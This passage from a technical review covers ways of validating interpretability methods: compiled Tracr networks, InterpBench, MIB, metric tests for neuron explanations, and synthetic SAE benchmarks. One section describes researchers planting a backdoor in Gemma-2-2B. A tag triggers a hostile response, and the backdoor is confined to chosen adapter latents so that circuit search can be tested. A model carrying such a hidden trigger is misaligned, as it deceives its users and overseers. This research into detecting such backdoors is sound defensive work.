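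Circuits can vary between runs because the search used too few examples, which more data will fix, or because several circuits fit equally well. In the second case, more data of the same kind won't help, because each run can still find a different circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the analysis with different seeds, datasets and interventions, and reporting all the circuits that fit instead of picking one. For the two-pathway network without extra interventions, this would mean reporting that either pathway is enough.

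Stability could also serve as a metric in a known-groups test, as Gerasimov and colleagues used it for SAE latents. A researcher would repeat the search several times on a trained network and on random copies, then compare how much the circuits found in each network overlap. More overlap in the trained network would be some evidence that the search responds to learned structure. But as with SAEs, a search can be perfectly stable and still wrong. For example, a search that breaks ties alphabetically would always return A from the two-pathway network and miss B.

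## Building networks with a known circuit

Researchers can't tell whether a circuit search has found the right components unless they already know which components those are. They don't know this for ordinary networks, so some build networks that implement an algorithm they have chosen. They either compute the weights from a program or train a network to follow the program's steps.

### Compiling a program into weights

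*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns programs in a language called RASP into working transformers. RASP has two main kinds of operation. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as MLP layers do. Select-aggregate operations choose a set of positions and average their values, as attention heads do.

One of the example programs, frac_prevs, calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

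```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0. The second line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over them. For the input "xacx", the values are:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
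| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, in which is_x depends on the tokens, and frac_prevs depends on is_x and the positions.
2. It works out which values each variable can take. With inputs of up to three tokens, frac_prevs can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It builds each operation separately. Here is_x becomes an MLP layer and frac_prevs becomes an attention head.
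4. It assigns these parts to layers. The transformer alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, so is_x goes into the first MLP layer and frac_prevs into the second attention layer. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing.
5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

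The finished network's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs, so anyone can read the variables directly. Trained networks are much messier. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero and that its variables never share dimensions.

An interpretability method can succeed on a compiled network because the weights have a simple form. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover RASP programs from compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs did the same thing as the originals. These are good results, but they depend on the simple form of the weights and don't show that the model could decompile a trained network.

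Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more natural by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The frac_prevs network worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original network. The original used a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single number. The program was therefore no longer an exact description of the network. They recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

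In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) used language models to write RASP programs and released 121 compiled transformers for testing interpretability methods. They advise against using the collection to develop new methods because it is small and its weights are very different from trained weights.

### Training a network to follow an algorithm

A network can give the right answer on every input without following the intended algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its two internal units are supposed to hold p and q separately, but each also contains a little of the other:

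unit 1 = 0.45p + 0.05q

unit 2 = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network outputs "true" if the units add up to more than 1. The sum is 1.05 when p and q are both 1 and well below 1 for every other input, so the output is always correct.

An interchange intervention reveals the problem. Unit 2 is 0.5 when p is 0 and q is 1, and unit 1 is 0.45 when p is 1 and q is 0. Copying that value of unit 1 into the first run should make both inputs count as true, but the sum is only 0.95, so the network outputs "false". Over all 32 possible swaps, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%, only slightly better than the 75% that always outputting "false" would get.

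Interchange intervention training (IIT) corrects this by including the swaps in training. Researchers assign each step V of the algorithm to a set of components Π(V) in the network. They then make the same swap in both and penalize any difference between the outputs:

L_IIT = Σ Loss(A(b; V ← s), N(b; Π(V) ← s))

Here A is the algorithm and N is the network. Each runs on a base input b, but with the value of V (in A) or Π(V) (in N) replaced by its value from a run on a source input s. In the small example, a single training update raised IIA to 100% without changing the network's answer to any ordinary input.

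IIT never swaps components that have no assigned step, so it can miss their effects on the output. Suppose one component is assigned to compute 3x + 2, and two unassigned components add x and subtract x. The output is correct because the two cancel out, and swapping the assigned component has the predicted effect. But if x is 1 and a researcher replaces the added x with its value from a run where x is 4, the output changes from 5 to 8.

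Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty to prevent this, and called the result strict interchange intervention training (SIIT):

L_strict = Σ Loss(y, N(b; U ← s))

L_behavior = Σ Loss(y, N(b))

U is a component outside the circuit and y is the correct output for b. The strictness loss penalizes the network if swapping U changes its answer. The behavior loss, which was already part of IIT, rewards correct answers when nothing is swapped. The training objective is a weighted combination of all three losses. Components outside the circuit can still contribute a constant, because swapping a constant changes nothing.

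### InterpBench and its checks

InterpBench is a set of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained with SIIT. They took 85 of the circuits from compiled RASP programs, of which GPT-4 wrote 26 and TracrBench supplied 59. The remaining network implements a simplified version of the indirect object identification circuit that other researchers proposed for GPT-2. Each network performs a single task, such as counting tokens, removing duplicates or classifying words by length. In the RASP-based networks, each attention head in the compiled circuit corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network.

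The published evaluation mostly covers 16 of the networks. Gupta and colleagues trained these until every tested swap inside the circuit had the predicted effect and no tested swap outside it changed the answer. On separate test data, swapping a component outside the circuit changed the output at most 9% of the time, and for most components it never did. Networks trained with plain IIT often failed this check, so the strictness loss seems necessary.

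The checks are less reassuring when researchers remove components in other ways. Replacing a single component outside the circuit with its average activation had little effect, but replacing it with zeros sometimes changed every output. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the components outside the circuit with their averages at once, only 7 of the 14 classification networks stayed above 90% accuracy. The frac_prevs network's accuracy fell to zero, partly because an error of 0.05 counted as a failure. With a tolerance of 0.25, its accuracy was 84%.

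These failures matter when validating a faithfulness metric, which could give the correct circuit a poor score just because removing everything else at once creates activations that never occurred in training. For the 69 networks added later, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random half of the components outside the circuit at once during training. This should reduce the problem, but the published checks don't include those networks.

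Gupta and colleagues judged realism in two ways, both by comparing SIIT networks with networks trained normally on the same tasks. For frac_prevs, they measured how much the distribution of weights differed from that of a normally trained network. The difference was 0.16 for the SIIT network and 6.87 for the compiled one, where 0 means identical distributions. This is weak evidence of realism, because shuffling all the weights would leave their distribution unchanged.

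In the other, better comparison, they ran the circuit search algorithm ACDC at many thresholds, replaced the outputs of the components it rejected with their averages, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the results for SIIT networks had an average correlation of 0.80 with those for normally trained networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) nevertheless describes the InterpBench networks only as "claimed to be more realistic".

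### Ranking circuit discovery methods

Knowing the circuit lets researchers score a search method directly. The usual score is AUROC over connections, the probability that the method ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it. Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC with two versions of subnetwork probing and two of edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection, which is much faster than replacing them one by one. A slower version, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several intermediate steps.

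| Method compared with ACDC | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 0.54 | 0.028 |

ACDC clearly beat EAP and subnetwork probing on components. Its advantage over subnetwork probing on connections was statistically significant, but it won only slightly more than half the time, so this is not a strong reason to prefer ACDC.

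Tan, Maynard and colleagues reused InterpBench in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) and found that its networks are less varied than their number suggests. Of the 84 networks they considered, 48 had the same circuit as one they kept, and one was defective. Many of the tasks apply a simple function to each number, such as doubling or cubing it, and so probably need only one MLP layer. A researcher who treats all 86 networks as separate circuits will overestimate how much evidence they provide.

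Tan and colleagues also tried to plant 30 more circuits with SIIT, using programs from TracrBench. One program took too long to compile, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behavior. Every network trained this way therefore needs to be checked.

Tan and colleagues then trained a graph neural network to predict which connections belong to a circuit, using networks whose circuits were known. On 16 new cases, its median AUROC was 0.946. But when they limited it to as many connections as the true circuit has, only about 53% of its choices were correct at the median, and it found about 46% of the circuit. EAP and ACDC did better on both measures despite slightly lower AUROCs.

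Because circuits are small, a method can have a high AUROC even when its top-ranked connections are all wrong. Suppose a network has 100 connections, 5 of them in the circuit, and a method ranks those 5 in places 6 to 10. Only 5 of the 95 connections outside the circuit rank higher, so the AUROC is 1 − 5/95, or about 0.947, but none of the method's top 5 connections are in the circuit. Researchers should report precision and recall at the size of the true circuit as well as the AUROC.

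Tan and colleagues' results also directly test faithfulness metrics. Their graph network recovered the known circuits better than subnetwork probing on components did, but subnetwork probing scored higher on faithfulness. One reason is that subnetwork probing learns to preserve a network's behavior, which is what faithfulness measures. Sets of connections other than the known circuit can also preserve that behavior, so a higher faithfulness score doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate circuit.

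### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark with two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding variables inside a network. It covers four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Most of the networks are ordinary language models, ranging from GPT-2 to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The only network with a known circuit is a small transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained on indirect object identification in the style of InterpBench.

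For the ordinary models, they score circuits by faithfulness:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the answer for an altered prompt. N is the full network, C is the circuit and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. Two scores average over circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, so that neither depends on a single size. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average of |1 − f|, so 0 is best. The other score is the average of f itself, which rewards methods for finding the components that help performance.

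The track for variables has no known answers either. Researchers propose an algorithm for each task and measure IIA. For two-digit addition, they propose that the model represents whether to carry a one. Distributed alignment search reached an IIA of 65% in the best layer of Llama 3.1 and 35% in the best layer of Gemma 2. The search may have missed the variable, or the models may add numbers in another way, and the benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

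*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used both tracks. Combining several methods worked well for finding circuits. Nonlinear methods greatly improved results for finding variables, but this improvement needs a control with random networks, because Sutter and colleagues found that nonlinear maps can get nearly perfect IIA on models that haven't learned the task.

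Proposed circuits in ordinary models are a poor substitute for known ones, because a method that finds a different circuit may be correct. Gupta and colleagues swapped components in GPT-2 and found that some outside the published indirect object circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

### A planted circuit in a pretrained model

In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) planted circuits in Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained language model. They left its original weights fixed and added small trainable modules, called adapters, at 63 places across nine layers. Each adapter has 64 latents, at most 8 of which are active on any token. They trained the adapters to follow instructions and to give a fixed hostile response to a certain tag, which served as a backdoor.

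To control where the backdoor went, they let the backdoor examples update only the first few latents in each adapter. Removing those latents eliminated the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts, which confirms that the behavior depended on them. The researchers then checked whether their circuit search would pick latents from this planted set:

| Latents available to the backdoor in each adapter | Share of the found circuit inside the planted set | Share expected by chance |
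|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 42% | 1.6% |

The shares are medians of two or three networks and varied considerably. With 8 latents available, they ranged from 57% to 100%.

As a control, Masiak and colleagues trained networks in which the backdoor could use any latent. Only 11% of the circuits found in these networks lay in the first 8 latents of each adapter, about the share expected by chance. The search results therefore depended on where the backdoor was, not on a general bias toward those latents.

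Knowing which latents were planted still doesn't determine a single correct circuit. Keeping only the planted latents reproduced the backdoor in 2 of 11 networks, but a smaller subset of them was enough in all 11. Apparently some planted latents suppress the behavior when the rest of the adapter is off. Other circuits that worked included latents from outside the planted set. A method that returns one of these working circuits hasn't necessarily failed, so a perfect score shouldn't require an exact match with the planted latents.

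### How to build an absent twin

Nearly all of these benchmarks test whether a method can distinguish a network's circuit components from its other components. A method could do this perfectly and still report a convincing circuit in a network that has none. To test for that, researchers need a second network that performs the same task equally well but lacks the planted algorithm.

The simplest approach is to start from the same initial weights, use the same training data and drop the IIT and strictness losses, leaving only the behavior loss. This produces an ordinary network for the task. Gupta and colleagues trained networks like this to judge realism, but they didn't check whether the planted algorithm was absent.

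The universality hypothesis, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If it is true, a twin may well learn the planted algorithm without any encouragement, particularly on a simple task that a small network has few ways to solve. If the twin did learn it, a metric that gave both networks the same score would be correct.

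The hypothesis has exceptions. Before interchange intervention training (IIT), the network for "p and q" was right on every input but didn't keep its two inputs separate, so it behaved the same as the network after IIT but differed internally. The compressed sorting network also changed how it stored positions, even though its training encouraged it to match the original layer by layer.

Researchers therefore have to test each twin. They can measure IIA for the planted algorithm at the planted location and elsewhere, since the twin may use different components. They should decide beforehand which alignment maps to allow, because with a flexible enough map they could find the algorithm in almost any network. A low score shows only that the algorithm is absent in the forms they searched for. This check is circular if IIA is the metric they want to validate, since they would be choosing the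 twins by their IIA scores.

The two groups may also differ because of how researchers planted the circuit. Gupta and colleagues found that SIIT networks have very small gradients, possibly because they train to near-perfect accuracy on all the swaps. A gradient-based metric could therefore separate these networks from ordinary twins without detecting the circuit.

A better design is to use the same three losses to plant a different algorithm in the twin. For example, one group of networks could add three numbers by starting with the first two, and the other by starting with the last two, with the same task and kind of training for both. A metric that scores proposed algorithms should then give the first algorithm the higher score in the first group and the second algorithm the higher score in the other. Because the researchers chose both algorithms, they know which group each network belongs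 to without using the metric, though they should still check that the training worked.

The existing sets contain several kinds of negative case, but few complete absent twins:

| Set | Negative cases | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| TracrBench | Components outside each circuit | Networks that do the same task with another algorithm |
| InterpBench | Components outside each circuit, and the normally trained networks used to judge realism | Evidence that the normally trained networks lack the algorithm |
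| MIB | Connections outside the circuit in one network | Known circuits in the ordinary models, and any absent twin |
| Masiak and colleagues | Networks with an unconfined backdoor, and networks trained without the backdoor | A circuit search on the networks without the backdoor |

Masiak and colleagues' networks without the backdoor are true negatives for the behavior, and they follow instructions as well as the networks with it. But the circuit search gives a result only if the network shows the behavior, so it can't produce a false alarm on them. These networks could be more useful for testing a metric that doesn't first check for the behavior.

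### Do results transfer to naturally trained networks?

MIB allows a rough comparison because it includes one network with a planted circuit and several ordinary models for the same task. In its results on indirect object identification, a higher AUROC and a lower CMD are better.

| Method | AUROC, planted network | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
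| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

EAP-IG did well everywhere, which is the best evidence for transfer. It also had the highest median AUROC on Tan and colleagues' planted networks. Other methods were less consistent. Information flow routes, which looks for connections whose two ends have similar activations, matched one version of EAP-IG on the planted network but did badly on both ordinary models. Replacing each connection in turn was the best method on GPT-2 but worse than random on the planted network. Mueller and colleagues suspect it did badly there partly because they ran this slow method on fewer examples.

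For the ten methods tested on all three networks, the ranking on the planted network had a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the ranking on Qwen and almost zero with the ranking on GPT-2. The rankings on the two ordinary models correlated only moderately, at about 0.47, so the disagreement isn't all due to planting. Some of it may also come from comparing an AUROC with a faithfulness score, and a single planted network isn't enough to tell how typical that network is.

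Circuits seem harder to find in more realistic networks. ACDC's AUROC was usually at least as high on compiled networks as on the SIIT networks for the same tasks. Even the SIIT networks are much simpler than a language model, since each is small and performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders on the SIIT networks because these networks contain too few features for the results to mean much.

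Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which can't find circuits in such simple networks won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. But planted circuits may not be easier to find in every respect, because the small gradients may make them harder to find for methods that rely on gradients. EAP did poorly in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, yet it did well on GPT-2 in MIB. It also did much better when Tan and colleagues reran it on a different selection of InterpBench networks and used separate validation cases to choose how to turn its scores into circuits. Failure on networks with planted circuits is a good reason to investigate a method, but researchers should rule out side effects of the planting before rejecting the method.

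## Features and explanations known to be right or wrong

Researchers who know the correct explanation of part of a network can damage that explanation in a known way and check whether its score falls. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 metrics this way in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, inspired by the randomization tests for saliency maps. Each metric scores short descriptions, such as "dogs", of the inputs that activate a unit. A unit can be a neuron, an SAE latent or anything else in a network whose activity is a single number.

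### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on pets, and six test images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Three metrics give these scores to four possible descriptions:

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
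| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The neuron activates only on the three pets. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the description. It is perfect for "animal", even though that description also covers the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. Precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron. It is perfect for "dog" and "cat", although neither covers all the pets. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one of these. Only "pet" has a perfect IoU.

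In a common kind of human study, people see the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether a description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall. The raters never see animals that don't activate the neuron, such as the bear, so they can't discover that "animal" is too broad. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a human study that avoids this problem by measuring the correlation between description and activation over all inputs.

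### The missing labels and extra labels tests

The two label tests turn this example into a general check. A description becomes a list of labels, with a 1 for each input that fits it and a 0 for each input that doesn't. The missing labels test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half, which makes the description too narrow. The extra labels test makes it too broad by changing each 0 to a 1 with probability

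m / (n − m)

where m is the number of 1s and n is the number of inputs. This doubles the number of 1s on average. If the original description was right, both changes make it worse, so its score should fall.

Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled the metrics to run from 0 to 1 and ignored any fall smaller than 0.001. To pass, a metric's score had to fall for more than 90% of units in both tests. The researchers used eight sets of real units from image and language models, along with simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly and were active on between one in 10,000 and half of the inputs.

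| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Passes both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU, AUPRC |
| Biased toward narrow descriptions | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUROC, difference in mean activation |
| Biased toward broad descriptions | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUROC, correlation with oversampling |
| Poor on both tests | Accuracy, rank correlation with and without oversampling |
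| Unclear | Inverse AUPRC, weighted pointwise mutual information |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The "inverse" metrics swap the roles of the labels and the neuron's activity.

F1 and IoU had one weak result that the averages don't show. On the output neurons of a network that classifies scenes, removing half the labels lowered both scores for only 57% of neurons. The cutoff that decides when a neuron counts as active may explain this. If the cutoff is so high that a neuron counts as active on only 10 of the 100 images that show its concept, F1 is 20/110, or 0.18. Removing half the labels lowers it to about 10/60, or 0.17. Because this difference is so small, the score would stay the same or rise by chance about 40% of the time.

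IoU also had an unfair advantage in two of the eight sets. Nobody knew the correct descriptions of the hidden neurons in these sets, so Oikarinen and colleagues treated the label with the highest IoU as correct. This is a circular way to validate IoU, but IoU's success on the simulated neurons doesn't depend on how those labels were chosen.

Random labels are an artificial kind of mistake, so the researchers also replaced each description with the next broader category or a narrower one from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The same five metrics passed. AUROC failed again, but it detected 52% of the overly broad descriptions, compared with 17% when the extra labels were random.

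### Why rare activations cause failures

Most of the failures come from concepts that are rare. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 images and the description fits exactly those 10. The extra labels test adds about 10 wrong images:

| Metric | Correct labels | With 10 extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.999 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.9995 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.667 |

Half of the images that fit the new description don't activate the neuron, yet accuracy and AUROC barely change because both depend mostly on the 9,980 images that neither activate the neuron nor fit the description. Accuracy falls by the share of inputs that activate the neuron, so the fall approaches zero as activations become rarer. F1 falls by a third however rare they are. Counting falls smaller than 0.001 would therefore help accuracy for this neuron, but not for neurons that activate rarely enough.

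Results on real units fit this explanation. In the extra labels test, AUROC fell for only 30% of a classifier's output neurons on ImageNet, where each class appears in about 0.1% of the images. It fell for more than 90% of units on a collection of bird photographs, where every concept appeared in at least 5% of the images. SAE latents are designed to activate rarely, so the ImageNet result is more relevant to them.

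Oversampling strong activations causes a similar problem. To save on labeling, researchers often take half of their sample from the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and the other half at random, as Oikarinen and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues did for auto-interpretability scores. Their own version used 25 inputs of each kind. If a concept appears in 0.1% of inputs, the extra labels test adds wrong labels to roughly another 0.1%. The chance that 25 random inputs include one of these is

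1 − 0.999²⁵ ≈ 2.5%

In the simulation, correlation fell in 2.7% of cases at this frequency. In the other cases, the sample contained no evidence that the description was too broad. Correlation over all inputs passed the same test, so the sampling caused the failure. Researchers can still oversample strong activations if they weight the results to correct for it.

Korznikov and colleagues calculated their auto-interpretability scores from 50 passages that activated a latent and 50 random ones that didn't. A description that also covered some other rare kind of passage would probably have scored almost as high as one that didn't.

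Some metrics that fail the missing labels test are popular because they tolerate incomplete labels. Researchers sometimes generate images from a description and compare them with ordinary images, which they treat as not fitting it, although some do. A metric that hardly responds to these missing labels also can't show that a description is too narrow.

### Neurons with a known function

Each neuron in the last layer of an image classifier is trained to represent one class, so its right description is known. For a second test, Oikarinen and colleagues used these neurons and other units trained to detect a given concept. They scored every pairing of a unit with a description using each metric, then used AUPRC to measure how well the metric ranked the right pairings above the wrong ones. A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, and guessing gives almost 0.

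| Metric | 1,000 ImageNet classes | With 400 broader categories added | Average over ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.88 |
| AUPRC | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.999 | 0.859 | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 0.997 | 0.714 | 0.77 |
| Recall | 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with oversampling | 0.999 | 0.437 | 0.66 |

With only the 1,000 classes, almost any metric looks excellent, because most wrong descriptions have nothing to do with the neuron. Adding units and descriptions for broader categories adds wrong descriptions that are more plausible, and recall's score falls from 0.999 to 0.083. This is another example of spectrum bias. On average, precision does almost as well as F1, so failing a label test doesn't always make a metric much worse in practice.

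Cosine similarity came second overall, at 0.87, but it is sensitive to constant shifts in activations, a flaw that the label tests don't reveal. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of one set of units, cosine similarity's score on this test dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while correlation stayed at 0.89. The shift shouldn't matter, because a change to the biases in the network's next layer can cancel it. Correlation is the safer choice because it subtracts the averages before doing the same calculation.

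Training pushes output neurons to match their labels, so they may be easier to describe than hidden neurons. The tests also cover only what activates a unit, not its effect on the network's output. Oikarinen and colleagues present passing the label tests as necessary but not sufficient for a good metric.

### Synthetic activations with known features

A description can be perfectly accurate about an SAE latent that doesn't correspond to anything the language model uses. To check the latents themselves, researchers can use artificial activations like those that Korznikov and colleagues made, which follow the formula

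x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

Here x is an activation vector with 100 dimensions, and each fᵢ is one of 3,200 random directions. The value of bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is the feature's strength. About 20 features are active at a time.

They trained four SAE designs on these vectors. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. Matryoshka trains nested groups of latents, so that the first few have to reconstruct the input by themselves. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, both of which matched the data exactly.

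When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, despite explaining about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

The recovery rates of 43% for TopK and 7% to 9% for the other three designs come from a more realistic version. In that version, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most frequent.

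Rare features contribute very little to explained variance. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%. TopK recovered about five times as many features as the other designs but explained no more variance.

Korznikov and colleagues think TopK does better because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. But on the language model Gemma-2-2B, partly random versions of TopK scored about as well as the fully trained one, as with the other designs. The researchers conclude that TopK's advantage was an artifact of the simple synthetic data. They may be right, but the Gemma comparison used the metrics they had found unreliable, so it can't show how many true features TopK recovered there.

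### More realistic features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger synthetic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active at a time. They added several properties that they expect real features to have:

- A few features are common and most are rare, following a pattern like that of word frequencies.
- Two-thirds of the features form hierarchies. A "golden retriever" feature, for instance, could be active only if "dog" is too.
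- Features with the same parent exclude one another, as "dog" and "bird" would for a single animal.
- Some features tend to be active together for other reasons.

The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the same is probably true of SAEs for language models. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with true features one to one and averages the cosine similarities of their directions. F1 measures how well each latent detects when its closest true feature is active.

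Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but did badly on both MCC and F1. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but reconstructed the activations poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well. They were apparently using the accidental overlap between features to improve reconstruction.

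No SAE had an F1 above about 0.88. Ordinary probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed.

Korznikov and colleagues tested their own four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. With 20 active latents, Matryoshka had the lowest explained variance (0.77) and the lowest average similarity to the true features (0.31), while TopK had the highest of both (0.90 and 0.64). All four designs ranked in the same order on explained variance as on feature recovery. The two studies trained their SAEs differently and used slightly different definitions of recovery. Explained variance can evidently track recovery in one set of SAEs and not in another, so it is risky to rely on when the true features are unknown.

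### Which SAE metrics track recovery

Chanin used the benchmark to check sparse probing against the ground truth, along with the two SAEBench metrics whose scores got worse as training continued, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR). TPP removes the latents that matter most for one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms the probe for that category more than the probes for related ones. SCR starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

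Chanin made synthetic versions of these tasks and scored 35 SAEs of five designs. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and MCC:

| Metric | Setting | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 1 latent | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 latents | 0.87 |
| TPP | 10 latents removed | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 latents removed | 0.60 |
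| SCR | 10 latents removed | 0.65 |
| SCR | 500 latents removed | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best. As a control, Chanin repeated it with features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, and the correlations ranged from −0.41 to 0.23. TPP correlated better with MCC on these control features than on those the SAEs should have learned, so even its correlation of 0.60 is doubtful evidence that TPP measures recovery.

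The clearest failure involved an SAE that Chanin constructed with exactly the right directions and activations. At the standard setting, which removes 10 latents, SCR ranked this SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Sparse probing can reveal a poor SAE but can barely distinguish between better ones. With 16 latents, its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

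Auto-interpretability and causal editing need real text or a real language model, so they can't be tested on synthetic activations. Chanin took an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder, which gave each latent another latent's direction. The causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Auto-interpretability stayed at 0.79 and sparse probing at 0.86, because both depend only on when latents are active. Sparse probing can track MCC among ordinary SAEs, probably because SAEs that activate their latents at the right times also tend to learn the right directions. Shuffling the decoder breaks that link, so a high probing score is no longer evidence that the directions are right.

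### If features are not fixed directions

In both synthetic datasets, an activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that this may not be true of every concept in a real network. A network might, for example, arrange the days of the week around a circle. An SAE could reconstruct the circle well by giving each day its own latent, but there would be no single correct set of directions to compare those latents with. Under another proposal, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, attention in transformers produces regions with flat sides and corners instead of independent directions.

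Even if the assumption is false, a metric's failure on synthetic data disproves any general claim that a high score guarantees the right features. For example, one SAE explains 71% of the variance while missing over 90% of the features. But the failure doesn't show how often the metric is misleading about real networks. In real networks, a metric that ignores fixed directions might measure something more useful, and one that tracks MCC closely might measure the wrong thing. The label tests avoid this problem because they need only a unit's activity and a list of the inputs that fit its description.

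Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw a stronger conclusion about the SAEs themselves. They argue that because SAEs are designed for activations that are sparse sums of directions, a design that fails when this assumption holds has little hope on a real model. This is reasonable if the synthetic data are also easier than real activations in other ways, but they might not be. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, the cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbor is typically about 0.37, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Features in a real network might overlap less than in either dataset, in which case an SAE could do better on real activations than on synthetic ones.

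Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that their benchmark reproduces patterns from real language models, where Matryoshka SAEs score well despite poor reconstruction and Matching Pursuit SAEs score poorly despite good reconstruction. This is some evidence that the benchmark's data are realistic. However, the scores on real models come from SAEBench, which includes the metrics that Chanin later found unreliable.

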